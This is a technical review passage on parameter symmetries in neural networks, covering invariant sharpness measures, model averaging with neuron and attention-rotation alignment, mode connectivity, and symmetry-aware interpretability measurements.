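Invariant measures of sharpness can disagree. Da Silva and colleagues also use a second metric, under which a weight change (δa, δb) in the two-weight model has squared size (bδa)² + (aδb)². With ρ = 0.1, the sharpness under this metric is 0.0100 at every exact solution, whatever the target product. Under the first metric, it is 0.0115 for a target of 1 and four times that, 0.046, for a target of 2. Da Silva and colleagues compare choosing a metric to choosing a preconditioner for an optimiser.

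It might be more natural to measure a weight change by its effect on the outputs. Dong and Cheng define their quotient metric from the outputs on a finite sample of inputs, and *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* describes a related approach that replaces ordinary distance with the Fisher matrix. Such a metric removes every parameter symmetry without requiring a list of them. But for squared error the Hessian equals the Fisher matrix at an exact fit, so the curvature relative to that metric is 1 in every direction that is not flat, and its trace only counts those directions. The measure is invariant, but it gives no information beyond that count about how well the network will generalise.

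### Quotient flatness and its generalisation theorem

Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, proves a bound on test error for networks that fit all n training examples exactly under squared error. Quotient flatness is the trace of the loss's Hessian on the quotient space. Despite its name, lower values mean a flatter solution. At an exact fit it equals

Flat = (1/n) Σ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²,

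where ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient of the output for input xᵢ, taken on the quotient space. The definition works for any smooth group of symmetries at points where the quotient is a smooth space, so it excludes dead and duplicated neurons.

The proof first shows that a low value of Flat limits how steeply the output changes as the input moves away from a training example. If most test inputs lie close to training inputs, the network's errors on them must then be small too. The resulting bound is

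mean squared test error ≤ 2νr²(K·Flat + s²) + 4M²u.

Here r is the radius of a ball around each training input, u is the share of test inputs outside all the balls, and ν limits how unevenly the other test inputs are spread among the balls. The target function changes by at most s per unit of distance, M bounds the size of the outputs, and K depends on the first layer, the metric and the shortest training input. The theorem also assumes that the network is linear, up to a constant, within each ball. High-dimensional data are often so spread out that either r or u must be large, which weakens the bound.

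Miyagawa tested the theorem on small ReLU networks with 25 training inputs in four dimensions, drawing every test input from within 0.15 of a training input. Of 32 networks, 28 fitted the data closely enough, and all 28 had errors below the bound. This is consistent with the theorem, but the test inputs were chosen to satisfy its covering condition. Miyagawa gives no correlation between quotient flatness and test error, and notes that such relationships are difficult to reproduce in deep networks.

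The bound also does not justify comparing two networks by Flat alone, because information about the function can be in either Flat or K, depending on the metric. For the two-weight model with inputs of ±1, the output-based metric gives Flat = 1 for every product p, and K must equal p² to account for the slope. The metric based on proportional changes gives Flat = 2p² and K = ½. The bound depends on distances between inputs too, and Dinh and colleagues had already warned that rescaling or otherwise preprocessing the inputs changes measures based on input gradients.

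A second theorem bounds quotient flatness. If stochastic gradient descent on the quotient space, with batch size B and step size η, is stable at a solution, then Flat is at most 2B/η. Ordinary gradient descent takes different steps, and its stability depends on the position along the orbit, which the quotient space leaves out. The theorem therefore does not explain which solutions ordinary training reaches.

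### When the flattest solutions generalise

Rescaling can increase a solution's sharpness without limit but cannot reduce it below a certain value. In the two-weight model, a² + b² is never less than 2|ab|. In *Flatness and Generalization*, Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) use this lower limit to recover a link between flatness and test error. They study networks with one hidden layer, homogeneous activations such as ReLU or z², and enough neurons to fit the data exactly. The inputs are Gaussian, and the labels depend on only a few directions in the input space.

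One measure of a solution's sharpness is the smallest Hessian trace that rescaling can reach. If each ReLU neuron's incoming weight vector has length 1 and its outgoing weight is vⱼ, this minimum is about √d·Σ|vⱼ|, where d is the number of input dimensions. Rescaling doesn't change this minimum, so all networks that differ only by rescaling have the same sharpness under this measure.

The first result concerns solutions that fit the training data but generalise badly because their incoming weights are nearly perpendicular to the directions that matter. For ReLU networks with n training examples, even the flattest rescaling of such a solution has a sharpness at least about √n times the lowest possible value, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 10,000 examples, this is a factor of about 100. These bad solutions therefore cannot be among the flattest, although rescaling can make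 good solutions arbitrarily sharp.

Their second result is that every solution whose sharpness is within a constant factor of the lowest possible generalises well, if a small network can closely approximate the target and the labels contain very little noise. The standard deviation of the noise must shrink faster than 1/√(mn), where m is the number of neurons and n is the number of examples. For the 5,000 neurons and 500 examples in their experiments, 1/√(mn) is about 0.0006, and few real datasets have labels that accurate.

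The experiments mostly agree with the theory. When the labels depended on one direction, the flattest solution generalised for every activation tested except ReLU, even though the ReLU experiment had no label noise. When the labels were sums over five directions, it generalised in all cases. Vardhan and colleagues also discuss two published counterexamples in which the flattest solutions generalise badly. Both rely on discrete inputs, such as vectors whose entries are each 1 or −1, so they do not contradict the theorems for Gaussian inputs. Whether flatness guarantees good generalisation thus depends on the assumptions about the data. The theorems do not show that training reaches the flattest solutions.

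### How to report sharpness

The measures differ in the changes of weights they ignore and in what they take to compute.

| Measure | Unaffected by | Main computation |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Rotations and swaps | Repeated products of the Hessian with a vector |
| κ for a layer | Scaling of whole layers, rotations and swaps | The same, for one layer at a time |
| Adaptive sharpness | Scaling of neurons or layers, and swaps | A gradient for each step of the search |
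| Geodesic sharpness | The symmetries built into its metric | Gradients, plus small matrix equations for attention heads |
| Quotient flatness | The symmetries in the chosen group | One gradient per training example |

A number for sharpness is hard to interpret unless the report also includes:

1. **The loss and the data.** State the number of examples, the batch size, and whether the loss includes weight decay.
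2. **The definition.** Give the formula, the radius, the metric and any constant added to make a matrix invertible. For a worst-case measure, also give the number of search steps.
3. **An invariance test.** Rescale and rotate the network without changing its function, then measure again. Any difference beyond rounding or sampling error comes from the representation.
4. **The outcome.** State whether sharpness is meant to predict test loss, accuracy or the generalisation gap, and whether the test data come from the training distribution.
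5. **The comparison.** Give the number of networks, the settings that varied between them and the correlation with its sign. Also give the correlation among networks with the same learning rate, since sharpness may otherwise only reflect that setting.

The distinction between loss and accuracy in the fourth item matters even for an invariant measure. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9. Doubling its score raises the probability to 0.988 and lowers the curvature of the loss with respect to the score from 0.09 to 0.012, but does not change the predicted class or the accuracy. The two classifiers output different probabilities, so no parameter symmetry relates them, and correcting for symmetry does not remove this effect.

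For the two-weight model, a usable report could read, "The geodesic sharpness is 0.0115 on the full squared-error loss without weight decay, using radius 0.1 and the metric (δa/a)² + (δb/b)². The value is the same after rescaling the weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1)."

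## Comparing and averaging two trained networks

The weights (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) compute the same function, but their average, (1.25, 1.25), has a product of 1.56 and a loss of 0.16. For any two settings (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂), the averaged model has the product

½(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) − ¼(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂).

The first term is the average of the two functions. The second is an error that is zero only if one of the weights is the same in both networks. In this example, it adds 0.56.

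Differences in neuron order can do more damage. Suppose one network computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and another computes it with the two neurons in the opposite order. Averaging the incoming weights gives (1 − 1)/2 = 0 for both neurons, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. Rotations inside attention heads cause the same problem. Suppose two attention heads of dimension two have the same query–key product, but one has its query and key matrices rotated by a quarter turn relative to the other's. Averaging the matrices can then halve the product.

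People want to average networks because the result takes no more compute to run than one of the originals. Averaging often works without preparation when both networks started from the same pretrained weights. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that fine-tuned networks merge much better than independently trained ones, whose neurons are in unrelated orders.

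### Aligning two networks

The remedy is to keep network A fixed and replace network B with an equivalent network that is as close to A as possible.

The first step is to fix the scales by rescaling each ReLU neuron so that its incoming and outgoing weights have equal norm. This turns both (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) into (1, 1), and the balanced form can also help training. Rescaling takes one pass over the weights, or several in a deep network. For an attention head without rotary embeddings, one can choose the invertible matrix M so that W_QᵀW_Q = W_KᵀW_K, which leaves only a rotation or reflection undetermined. Apart from multiplying the weight matrices, the calculation uses only k × k matrices.

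The next step is to pair up the neurons. In a network with one hidden layer, the score for pairing neuron i of A with neuron j of B is

Sᵢⱼ = wᵢᴬ·wⱼᴮ + vᵢᴬ·vⱼᴮ,

where w and v are the incoming and outgoing weights. Reordering neurons does not change the total size of the weights, so the pairing with the highest total score also gives the smallest distance between the networks. In the |x| example, the correct pairing scores 4 and the wrong one scores 0. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing of h neurons in about h³ operations, without trying all h! orderings.

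Deeper networks are harder because each layer's order affects the scores in the next. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, prove that finding the best orders is NP-hard once there are two or more hidden layers. They compare three practical methods:

- Weight matching solves one layer's pairing while holding the others fixed, then repeats this for each layer until nothing changes. It needs no data and takes from seconds to a few minutes.
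- Activation matching pairs neurons that respond similarly to the same inputs. It needs at most one pass through the training data, and each layer is a separate problem.
- Learned matching adjusts the pairing by gradient descent to lower the loss of the averaged network. It gave the best results but was by far the most expensive.

For attention heads, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, give an exact formula for the best rotation. Ignoring biases, and writing tokens as row vectors, the task is to minimise

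‖W_Qᴮ R − W_Qᴬ‖² + ‖W_Kᴮ R − W_Kᴬ‖²

over all rotations and reflections R. A rotation preserves norms, so only the overlap between the matrices matters. Let S = (W_Qᴮ)ᵀW_Qᴬ + (W_Kᴮ)ᵀW_Kᴬ, and let its singular value decomposition be PΣTᵀ. The best R is PTᵀ. The same formula works for values and outputs. Matching the attention layers took 1.6 seconds for one language model and 1.7 for another, compared with 51 minutes or more to fine-tune either model.

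Comparing independently trained transformers also requires matching the rotation of the residual stream and the order of the heads. A single decomposition of a d × d matrix gives the rotation. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) pairs heads by comparing their query–key and value–output products, which do not depend on the rotations inside each head. The residual rotation has to be matched before the neurons and heads, because otherwise the two networks' neuron and head weights refer to different coordinates. Since each match affects the others, one can repeat the whole sequence.

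After alignment, the distance between the weights no longer includes the differences that the matching removed. Researchers usually test whether averaging will work by measuring the loss barrier, the highest loss on the straight line between the two networks' weights minus the average loss at its ends. Two networks with a barrier near zero are called linearly mode connected.

### Curved paths and straight lines

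A low-loss curve can connect two trained networks even when loss rises along the straight line between them. In 2018, Timur Garipov and colleagues, and separately Felix Draxler and colleagues, found curves between independently trained networks along which both training and test loss stayed almost constant. Garipov's method searches for such a curve by minimising the average loss along it.

In the two-weight model, a path with one bend has a much lower peak loss than a straight line. Going from (2, 0.5) to (0.5, 2) through (1, 1) keeps the loss below 0.008, while the straight line reaches 0.16. The loss is zero everywhere on the hyperbola.

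*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) derives such curves from continuous symmetries instead of searching for them. If a symmetry g takes one solution to another and has a logarithm, applying exp(t log g) to the first solution for t from 0 to 1 traces a path of constant loss to the second. In this example, g multiplies a by ¼ and b by 4, and the path is (2·4⁻ᵗ, 0.5·4ᵗ).

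The same approach gives the number of separate valleys when l square weight matrices must multiply to a fixed invertible matrix. No matrix can have determinant zero, so each determinant keeps its sign along any path of exact solutions. The product of the determinants has a fixed sign, which leaves 2ˡ⁻¹ sign combinations, with one valley for each, whatever the width. For the two-weight model, these valleys are the two branches of the hyperbola. Swapping two neurons in a layer reverses the signs of two neighbouring determinants, so if each layer has at least two neurons, reordering them can bring any two solutions into the same valley.

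The straight line between two solutions in one valley can still cross a high barrier. The average of (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) has a loss of 300, and more extreme rescalings raise it without limit. Zhao and colleagues prove that the barrier can grow without limit in any network that can fit its nonzero targets exactly and has a homogeneous activation, such as leaky ReLU, before its last layer. Under a further condition, even the best reordering of the neurons in the last hidden layer does not prevent this. Balancing the scales before averaging removes this kind of barrier, and ordinary training may rarely produce it because training reaches only a small part of each valley.

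The barrier also depends on how sharply the valley bends. If a path of constant loss has curvature at most κ and its ends are a distance D apart, Zhao and colleagues bound the distance from the straight line to the valley by

1/κ − √(1/κ² − D²/4).

Between (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), κ is 0.71 and D is 2.12, which gives a bound of 0.48. The actual distance is 0.35.

### How well neuron matching works

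Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent have no barrier between them once their neurons are suitably reordered. Ainsworth and colleagues supported this by matching the neurons of two ResNets trained independently on CIFAR-10, which left no barrier between them. For networks trained on ImageNet, a larger dataset, matching reduced the barrier but did not remove it.

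Git Re-Basin lowers the barrier between two networks much more when the networks are wider. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, measured the barrier at the midpoint between pairs of ResNets. With Git Re-Basin, it fell from 3.29 to 2.04 at normal width and from 2.64 to 0.51 at eight times that width.

Part of the loss barrier that remains after matching neurons can come from averaging itself. If two matched neurons receive inputs with variance 1 and correlation 0.5, the average of those inputs has variance 0.75, so later layers receive weaker signals. In 2022, Keller Jordan and colleagues reduced barriers further by rescaling these inputs after averaging.

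To merge more than two networks, Git Re-Basin repeatedly aligns each network with the average of the others, but *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average may itself be a bad network. The paper proposes merging the networks in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, which takes more computation.

### Transformers need more than neuron matching

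In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, bringing weights closer together did not always produce a useful average. For DeBERTa, a language model fine-tuned to recognise names in text, rotation matching raised the score of a simple average from 27.5 to 31.3. On text from a different source, the score rose from 10.8 to 23.3. The scores for RoBERTa, a smaller model, hardly changed. For two image transformers, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 7.6% to 10.2%, about the accuracy of random guessing among ten classes.

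Theus and colleagues went further by training the transformations. At each step, their method mixes the two networks in random proportions, measures the mixture's loss and adjusts the residual rotation and the pairings of heads and neurons to lower that loss. For small image transformers on CIFAR-10, the barrier was 1.69 without alignment, 0.36 after weight matching and 0.00 after learned matching. For a small version of GPT-2, the corresponding barriers were 4.35, 1.57 and 0.41. Learned matching left the pairings essentially unchanged, and most of the improvement came from refining the residual rotation.

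*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) extended this to public models with up to about 7 billion weights. Li and Shen also train the invertible matrices inside attention heads, and their dual version transforms both networks instead of one. The table gives barriers for image transformers (ViT) on ImageNet and Pythia language models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

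| Model | No alignment | Weight matching | Learned matching | Dual learned matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 6.57 | 6.50 | 2.00 | 0.82 |
| ViT-Large | 6.47 | 6.48 | 1.23 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

At this scale, the low-compute method barely helps. Learned matching takes between several hours and a day on one graphics processor for most of these models, and about a day on four processors for the largest. Leaving out the matrices inside the heads raises the dual method's barrier from 0.82 to 1.48 for ViT-Base and from 0.18 to 0.37 for Pythia-160M. For Pythia, the query–key matrices contributed nothing to this difference, possibly because its rotary embeddings leave fewer query–key symmetries to use.

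The one-sided version can reach every average function that the dual version can. Li and Shen prove that transforming both networks is equivalent to transforming one by a relative amount and then applying a common symmetry to the result. The dual version's lower barriers must therefore come from easier optimisation.

The language-model barriers probably make the merged models look better than they are. Li and Shen trained the transformations on WikiText and measured the barriers on its test set. For the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia, the original networks have perplexities of about 13, but a 90/10 mixture of them has a perplexity of 9.7. Transforming the weights cannot improve the original networks, so the mixture has probably adapted to WikiText. On science exam questions from the SciQ benchmark, Pythia-1B scored 83.9%, the unaligned average 35.5% and the dual-matched average 64.4%. Matching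 recovered much of the lost ability, but the average is probably still far worse than either original. On ARC-Easy, a second set of science questions, the corresponding scores were 56.7%, 29.1% and 37.2%, so matching recovered much less.

Model size alone does not determine the barrier. OLMo-7B, a language model similar in size to the largest Pythia, still had a barrier of 1.53. Its perplexity was 52 at the midpoint, compared with about 11 at the endpoints.

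### What a remaining barrier means

A loss barrier that remains after alignment may mean that the search missed the best match or left out a symmetry. It may also mean that the networks compute different functions, a difference no symmetry can remove. Ainsworth and colleagues construct solutions that no reordering of neurons can connect by a low-loss straight line. Ordinary training did not produce these solutions, so they do not contradict Entezari's conjecture, but they show that connectivity depends on the training method as well as the architecture.

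Zhao and colleagues cite two studies from 2023 in which the networks had learned different things. Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues found that language models without a linear connection used different strategies to generalise. Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues found that a missing connection indicated that the networks relied on different attributes of the input. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) also finds that the predictions of its Bayesian networks fall into several distinct groups, which equivalent weights cannot explain.

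### Building networks without the symmetries

A more direct test of whether symmetries matter is to train networks that lack them. In the two-weight model, fixing b at 1 leaves a as the only trainable weight. Every successful run then ends at a = 1, so averaging the runs' weights gives the same network.

Lim and colleagues do this for larger networks in two ways. The first fixes some of each neuron's incoming weights at random values, in a different pattern for each neuron. Swapping two neurons would then move trainable weights into fixed positions, so it is no longer a symmetry. The second keeps all the weights trainable but replaces the activation with

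σ(z) = sigmoid(Fz) ⊙ z,

where F is a fixed random matrix and the sigmoid function squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. Because F mixes the neurons, reordering or rescaling them changes the result.

The table gives barriers at the midpoint. Only the second column uses alignment.

| Network and data | Standard | Git Re-Basin | Fixed weights | Mixed activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, handwritten digits | 0.19 | About 0 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
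| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.29 | 2.04 | 0.93 | 2.52 |
| ResNet, eight times wider | 2.64 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.49 |
| Graph network, citations between papers | 1.48 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Fixing weights also made the training loss more likely to fall steadily along the straight line from the starting weights to the trained weights. It did so in all 300 ResNets with fixed weights, but in only 26% of standard ones.

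Bayesian inference improved too, though usually by less. A common approximation fits a single Gaussian to the posterior, which works better when the posterior has one peak than when it has many equivalent ones. With this method, a 16-layer feedforward network reached 13.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 55.2% when some of its weights were fixed. The other gains were at most about 2 percentage points, and a 20-layer ResNet showed no gain on CIFAR-10.

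Fixing weights slows training and sometimes lowers accuracy. Standard ResNets took 11 passes through the data to reach 70% training accuracy, while those with the strongest version of the fixed weights took up to 72. Across two collections of 10,000 ResNets each, average test accuracy was 73.8% for standard networks and 64.0% for those with fixed weights. The networks with fixed weights had almost no gap between training and test accuracy, but this is of little benefit because both accuracies were lower than in standard networks.

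These results support the idea that symmetries obstruct averaging, but they do not isolate the effect of exact symmetry. Lim and colleagues prove that the mixed activation has neither swap nor scaling symmetries, yet it helped less than Git Re-Basin did for standard networks. For the method that fixes some weights, their proof rules out swap symmetries when the fixed values are zero, but in practice the method needed values much larger than typical weights. With small fixed values, swapping two neurons is not an exact symmetry but may change the function only slightly, so many nearly equivalent copies remain.

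Both networks in each comparison contain the same large fixed weights, which may encourage corresponding neurons to learn similar roles. This could also explain part of the result, and it resembles the advantage of starting from shared pretrained weights. But networks with fixed weights did not always end up closer together. In the two collections of ResNets, they were on average 50% further apart per weight than standard networks, so distance in weight space is an unreliable guide to whether two networks can be averaged.

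### Networks that take weights as input

Some models take the weights of another network as input and predict its properties, such as its accuracy. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to keep these models from making different predictions for equivalent weights. One is to use a model whose output does not depend on the order of the neurons. Another is to treat the network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as connections, so that the order of the neurons has no effect. Probing methods avoid alignment by running the network on chosen inputs and using its outputs.

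Lim and colleagues tested how much symmetry hinders models that take a network's weights as input by having them predict the accuracy of ResNets. An ordinary feedforward model that read the weights as a single list explained 33% of the variance in accuracy for standard ResNets and 59% for ResNets with some weights fixed. StatNN, which ignores neuron order, explained about 98% for both. But DeepSets, which also ignores neuron order, improved from 86% to 94%, so fixing the weights must have made the task easier in some way other than removing neuron swaps.

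## Reading meaning from learned weights

A claim about what a network computes, when it is based on inspecting the weights, must hold for every equivalent setting of those weights. As with sharpness, one can check this by transforming the weights with a known symmetry and measuring again.

The table applies this test to some common measurements.

| Quantity | Same for equivalent weights? | Reason, or a better quantity |
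|---|---|---|
| A single weight | No | Rescaling changes it. The product of paired weights, such as ab, stays the same. |
| Norm of the weights into a ReLU neuron (a row norm) | No | Rescaling changes it. Its product with the norm of the outgoing weights stays the same. |
| Ranking of weights by size | No | Rescaling can reorder it. Removing each part and measuring the change in the outputs avoids this. |
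| Query–key product W_Q W_Kᵀ | Yes, for symmetries inside the head | A rotation of the residual stream rotates it. |
| Singular values of that product | Yes, in models with RMSNorm | Rotations preserve them. One must first multiply any normalisation gains into the matrices. |
| Cosine between two query vectors | No | An invertible matrix inside the head changes it. The attention patterns stay the same. |

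Which quantities carry information depends on the architecture. A GELU neuron has no rescaling symmetry, for example, so the norm of its incoming weights can carry information that a ReLU neuron's cannot. Even a quantity that is the same across all equivalent weights may not be useful, because a large singular value, for instance, may belong to a direction that never occurs in the data.

### When rescaling reverses a ranking

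Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent with variance 1, and the target is 3x₁ + x₂. The model f(x₁, x₂) = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂ fits this target exactly with weights (a₁, b₁) = (1, 3) and (a₂, b₂) = (2, 0.5). Judged by the first-layer weights a₁ and a₂, x₂ looks twice as important as x₁. Rescaling the first pair to (10, 0.3) leaves the function unchanged but makes x₁ look five times as important as x₂.

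The same change makes magnitude pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting its smallest weights, delete the wrong weight. Before the rescaling, the smallest weight is b₂ = 0.5, and deleting it removes x₂ from the model and raises the loss to 0.5. Afterwards, the smallest weight is b₁ = 0.3, and deleting it removes x₁ and raises the loss to 4.5.

Rankings based on gradients have the same problem. Multiplying one matrix of an attention head's query–key pair by c and dividing the other by c changes the squared length of the pair's gradient to αc² + β/c², where α and β are constants. Because a suitable c can make this arbitrarily large, *Same Function, Different Gradients* proves that rescaling can put the heads in any order, provided none of these gradients is zero. In the most extreme of its 14 pruning tests, two equivalent copies of a sentiment classifier made identical predictions before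 pruning. Each copy then lost 22 heads chosen by gradient size, and the two sets differed in four heads. Accuracy after pruning was 50.92% for one copy, close to the 50% expected from random guessing, and 94.84% for the other.

Those copies differed because the experiment rescaled them on purpose. The eight public models in the study were close to balance, and balancing them took scale factors between 0.837 and 1.077. Still, even the mildest rescalings tested changed some rankings. Balancing each pair before measuring led to the same pruning decisions for equivalent copies, and so did removing a head and observing the effect. Multiplying each weight by its own gradient also cancels the scale, since a·∂L/∂a and b·∂L/∂b both equal ab(ab − 1) in the two-weight model.

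Low-rank adapters allow more freedom, because any invertible matrix can mix their r components without changing the product BA. Depending on the mixture, deleting one component can change BA by as little as its smallest nonzero singular value, or by any larger amount. Statements such as "component 3 of this adapter matters most" therefore need a rule for choosing the components.

### What a claim about representations has to specify

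Much interpretability research studies activations, the numbers that pass between layers, instead of the weights themselves. A transformation of the weights often changes these too. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a claim about activations is incomplete until it specifies four things:

- the object, such as a vector, a line or a subspace, and how it changes with the coordinates
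- the procedure that computes the object
- the property that the claim asserts of it
- the equivalence group, which contains the coordinate changes that count as mere redescription.

When we change coordinates and rerun the procedure, the object it produces must transform accordingly, and the property must stay the same. This must hold for a group of coordinate changes that includes every change the architecture's symmetries can cause at the point where we read the activations. Choosing a larger group makes the claim stronger.

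A steering vector and a linear probe can contain the same numbers but change differently when activations are rescaled. Researchers add a steering vector to the activations to change a model's behaviour, and use a linear probe's weights to read a property from the activations. Suppose both are (1, 1), so the cosine between them is 1. Doubling the first coordinate of every activation turns the steering vector into (2, 1). The probe must become (0.5, 1) to give the same readings, and the cosine falls to 0.8. Comparing the two by angle therefore requires a reason to exclude such rescaling.

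The method used to compute a direction from activations also matters. If an invertible linear map changes the activations, the same map changes the difference between the average activations of two groups of inputs. But stretching a coordinate can change which direction varies most, so the map does not always carry the old direction of greatest variance to the new one.

Yao and colleagues find shifts of this kind within single studies. For example, Andy Arditi and colleagues estimated one vector for a language model's tendency to refuse requests. They added it to activations, where its length matters, and also removed the activations' component along it, where only its direction matters. Both interventions worked, but the first supports a claim about the vector, including its length, and the second supports a claim about its direction alone.

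### Angles inside attention heads

An attention head's queries can be transformed by any invertible matrix, with a compensating change to its keys, without changing the attention scores. No definition of angle is preserved under all these transformations. Rotary embeddings allow fewer of them, but some still change angles. For example, the queries (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0) are perpendicular. Multiplying the first coordinate pair of every query by 3 and dividing the first pair of every key by 3 leaves every attention score unchanged, but the two queries become (3, 0, 1, 0) and (3, 0, −1, 0), with a cosine of 0.8.

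This affects KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. Equivalent models could discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues do not dispute that the method works in practice, only that these cosines explain the model's computation. They propose an invariant distance between keys k₁ and k₂,

d² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀΩ(k₁ − k₂),

where Ω is the average of qqᵀ over the queries q. This equals the average squared change in q·k from replacing one key with the other. Transforming the queries and keys together changes Ω and the keys in ways that cancel.

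Transformations inside a head don't change the residual stream, and the stream's own rotation symmetry preserves angles, so the architecture doesn't rule out claims about angles there. These claims still need evidence, because nearly perpendicular vectors are common in high dimensions. Two random directions in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional stream typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value.

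Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights, so angles between its queries are facts about a real object. But they hold that such a fact concerns only those weights and the training that produced them, and that extending it further requires checking that it recurs across training runs. One can also balance the query and key matrices before measuring angles. Without rotary embeddings, this leaves only rotations and reflections, so cosines between queries have definite values, though these values depend on the choice of balancing as the convention.

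François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, propose building the invariance into the model by computing with inner products between tokens and with products such as W_QᵀW_K. (They write the matrices in transposed form.) They set out the mathematics but do not test whether such models train well.

### What makes some coordinates special

A quantity can stay the same when the residual stream is rotated only if its calculation treats all axes alike. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) shows how parallel analysis, a standard statistical method for estimating how many components a set of activations has, fails this requirement. The method shuffles each coordinate's values separately across tokens, then keeps the components whose variance in the real data exceeds that in the shuffled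 data.

Suppose the activations vary along a single direction with variance 2. If that direction is a coordinate axis, shuffling leaves the variance at 2, so the component doesn't stand out. After a 45-degree rotation, two coordinates each have variance 1. Shuffling destroys the correlation between them, which reduces the variance along the component to about 1, so the component stands out.

Karasan used this method to judge whether a retrieved passage contained the evidence needed to answer a question. Switching to equivalent coordinates changed the component count in a median of 79% of cases across five language models, and the final judgement in a median of 26%. Rerunning the analysis with new random shuffles changed none of 1,200 judgements. Scores that do not depend on the rotation distinguished passages with the evidence from those without it about as well as this method did.

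Activation functions such as ReLU act on each neuron separately, so a neuron's own axis has a meaning that a mixture of neurons lacks. No such coordinate-by-coordinate operation acts on the value vectors inside an attention head, or on the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm.

Training can favour particular axes even where the architecture does not. Adam's updates depend on the choice of axes, although an L2 penalty is unchanged by rotation. In *Gauge Quant*, Bento and Seabra (2026) prove that rotations and reflections are the only linear maps that preserve the norm of every weight matrix. Analysts can also create special axes by using sparse autoencoders, which represent activations with codes that are mostly zero. The penalty that keeps these codes sparse leaves reorderings and sign flips of their coordinates as the only remaining symmetries.

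### Outliers that a rotation can reduce

Language models often have a few activations that are far larger than the rest. These outliers are a problem for quantisation, which stores numbers with few bits, because the largest value determines the spacing of the grid of storable values. With 4 bits and a symmetric grid, the vector (8, 0, 0, 0) needs a spacing of 8/7, or about 1.14. A rotation can turn it into (4, 4, 4, 4), which has the same length but needs a spacing of only about 0.57.

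Bento and Seabra's method, GaugeQuant, learns such rotations while a model trains. A penalty on large rotated activations adjusts the rotations but not the model's weights. For value vectors, the weights on either side absorb the rotation. Inside a SwiGLU layer, the activation function prevents this, so the rotation must run as an extra operation, which adds 3.2–5.1% to the layer's running time.

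The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text. The middle column is a control with the same extra training but no rotation.

| Model and precision | Original | Extra training | Extra training and rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, 16-bit | 9.24 | 9.56 | 9.56 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, 4-bit weights | 25.62 | 27.69 | 16.76 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, 4-bit weights and activations | 187.8 | 199.3 | 61.2 |
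| LLaMA-2 7B, 16-bit | 4.07 | 4.08 | 4.08 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, 4-bit weights | 11.16 | 13.22 | 5.45 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, 4-bit weights and activations | 8.22 | 9.25 | 6.73 |

At 16-bit precision the rotation made no difference, as expected for a symmetry. At 4 bits it reduced the damage in every row, so the outliers must depend on the coordinates, but only partly. Even with the rotation, perplexity stayed above 1,400 for both models when all of a token's activations shared one scale instead of having one per group of 128.

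The practical benefit is less certain. Bento and Seabra measured perplexity on a single passage of 2,048 tokens. With 4-bit weights and activations, Qwen's average accuracy on five reasoning tests rose from 39.95% in the control to 42.25% with rotation, but LLaMA-2's fell from 60.86% to 59.40%.

A large number in one coordinate of a value vector need not represent anything that functions as a unit in the model, because an equivalent model can spread the same number over many coordinates.

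### Degeneracies that carry information

An architecture's symmetries exist at every setting of its weights, including random ones before training, so finding them in a trained network reveals nothing about what it learned. Their conserved quantities reveal nothing about this either. In physics, planets with different energies move differently, but two solutions of the two-weight model with different imbalances a² − b² compute the same function. The imbalance depends only on where on the orbit training left the weights.

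Other degeneracies depend on what the network has learned. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, identify three kinds, each of which indicates that a layer does less than its size would allow:

- Some of a layer's activations are linear combinations of others on the training data. Each such dependence frees one weight for every neuron in the next layer.
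- The gradients that return to a layer are linearly dependent, so the later layers ignore some direction in its output, at least to first order.
- Several ReLU neurons are synchronised, meaning that they switch on and off for the same inputs.

Synchronised neurons, whose pre-activations are always all positive or all negative together, act as a small linear layer. If z is the vector of their pre-activations, then ReLU(Cz) = C·ReLU(z) for any matrix C without negative entries, and the next layer can undo C if C is invertible. A block of s synchronised neurons therefore has up to s² free directions instead of s. Ten neurons have 10 free directions if their firing patterns all differ, and up to 50 if they form two synchronised blocks of five. Attention heads with identical attention patterns can mix their value vectors in a similar way.

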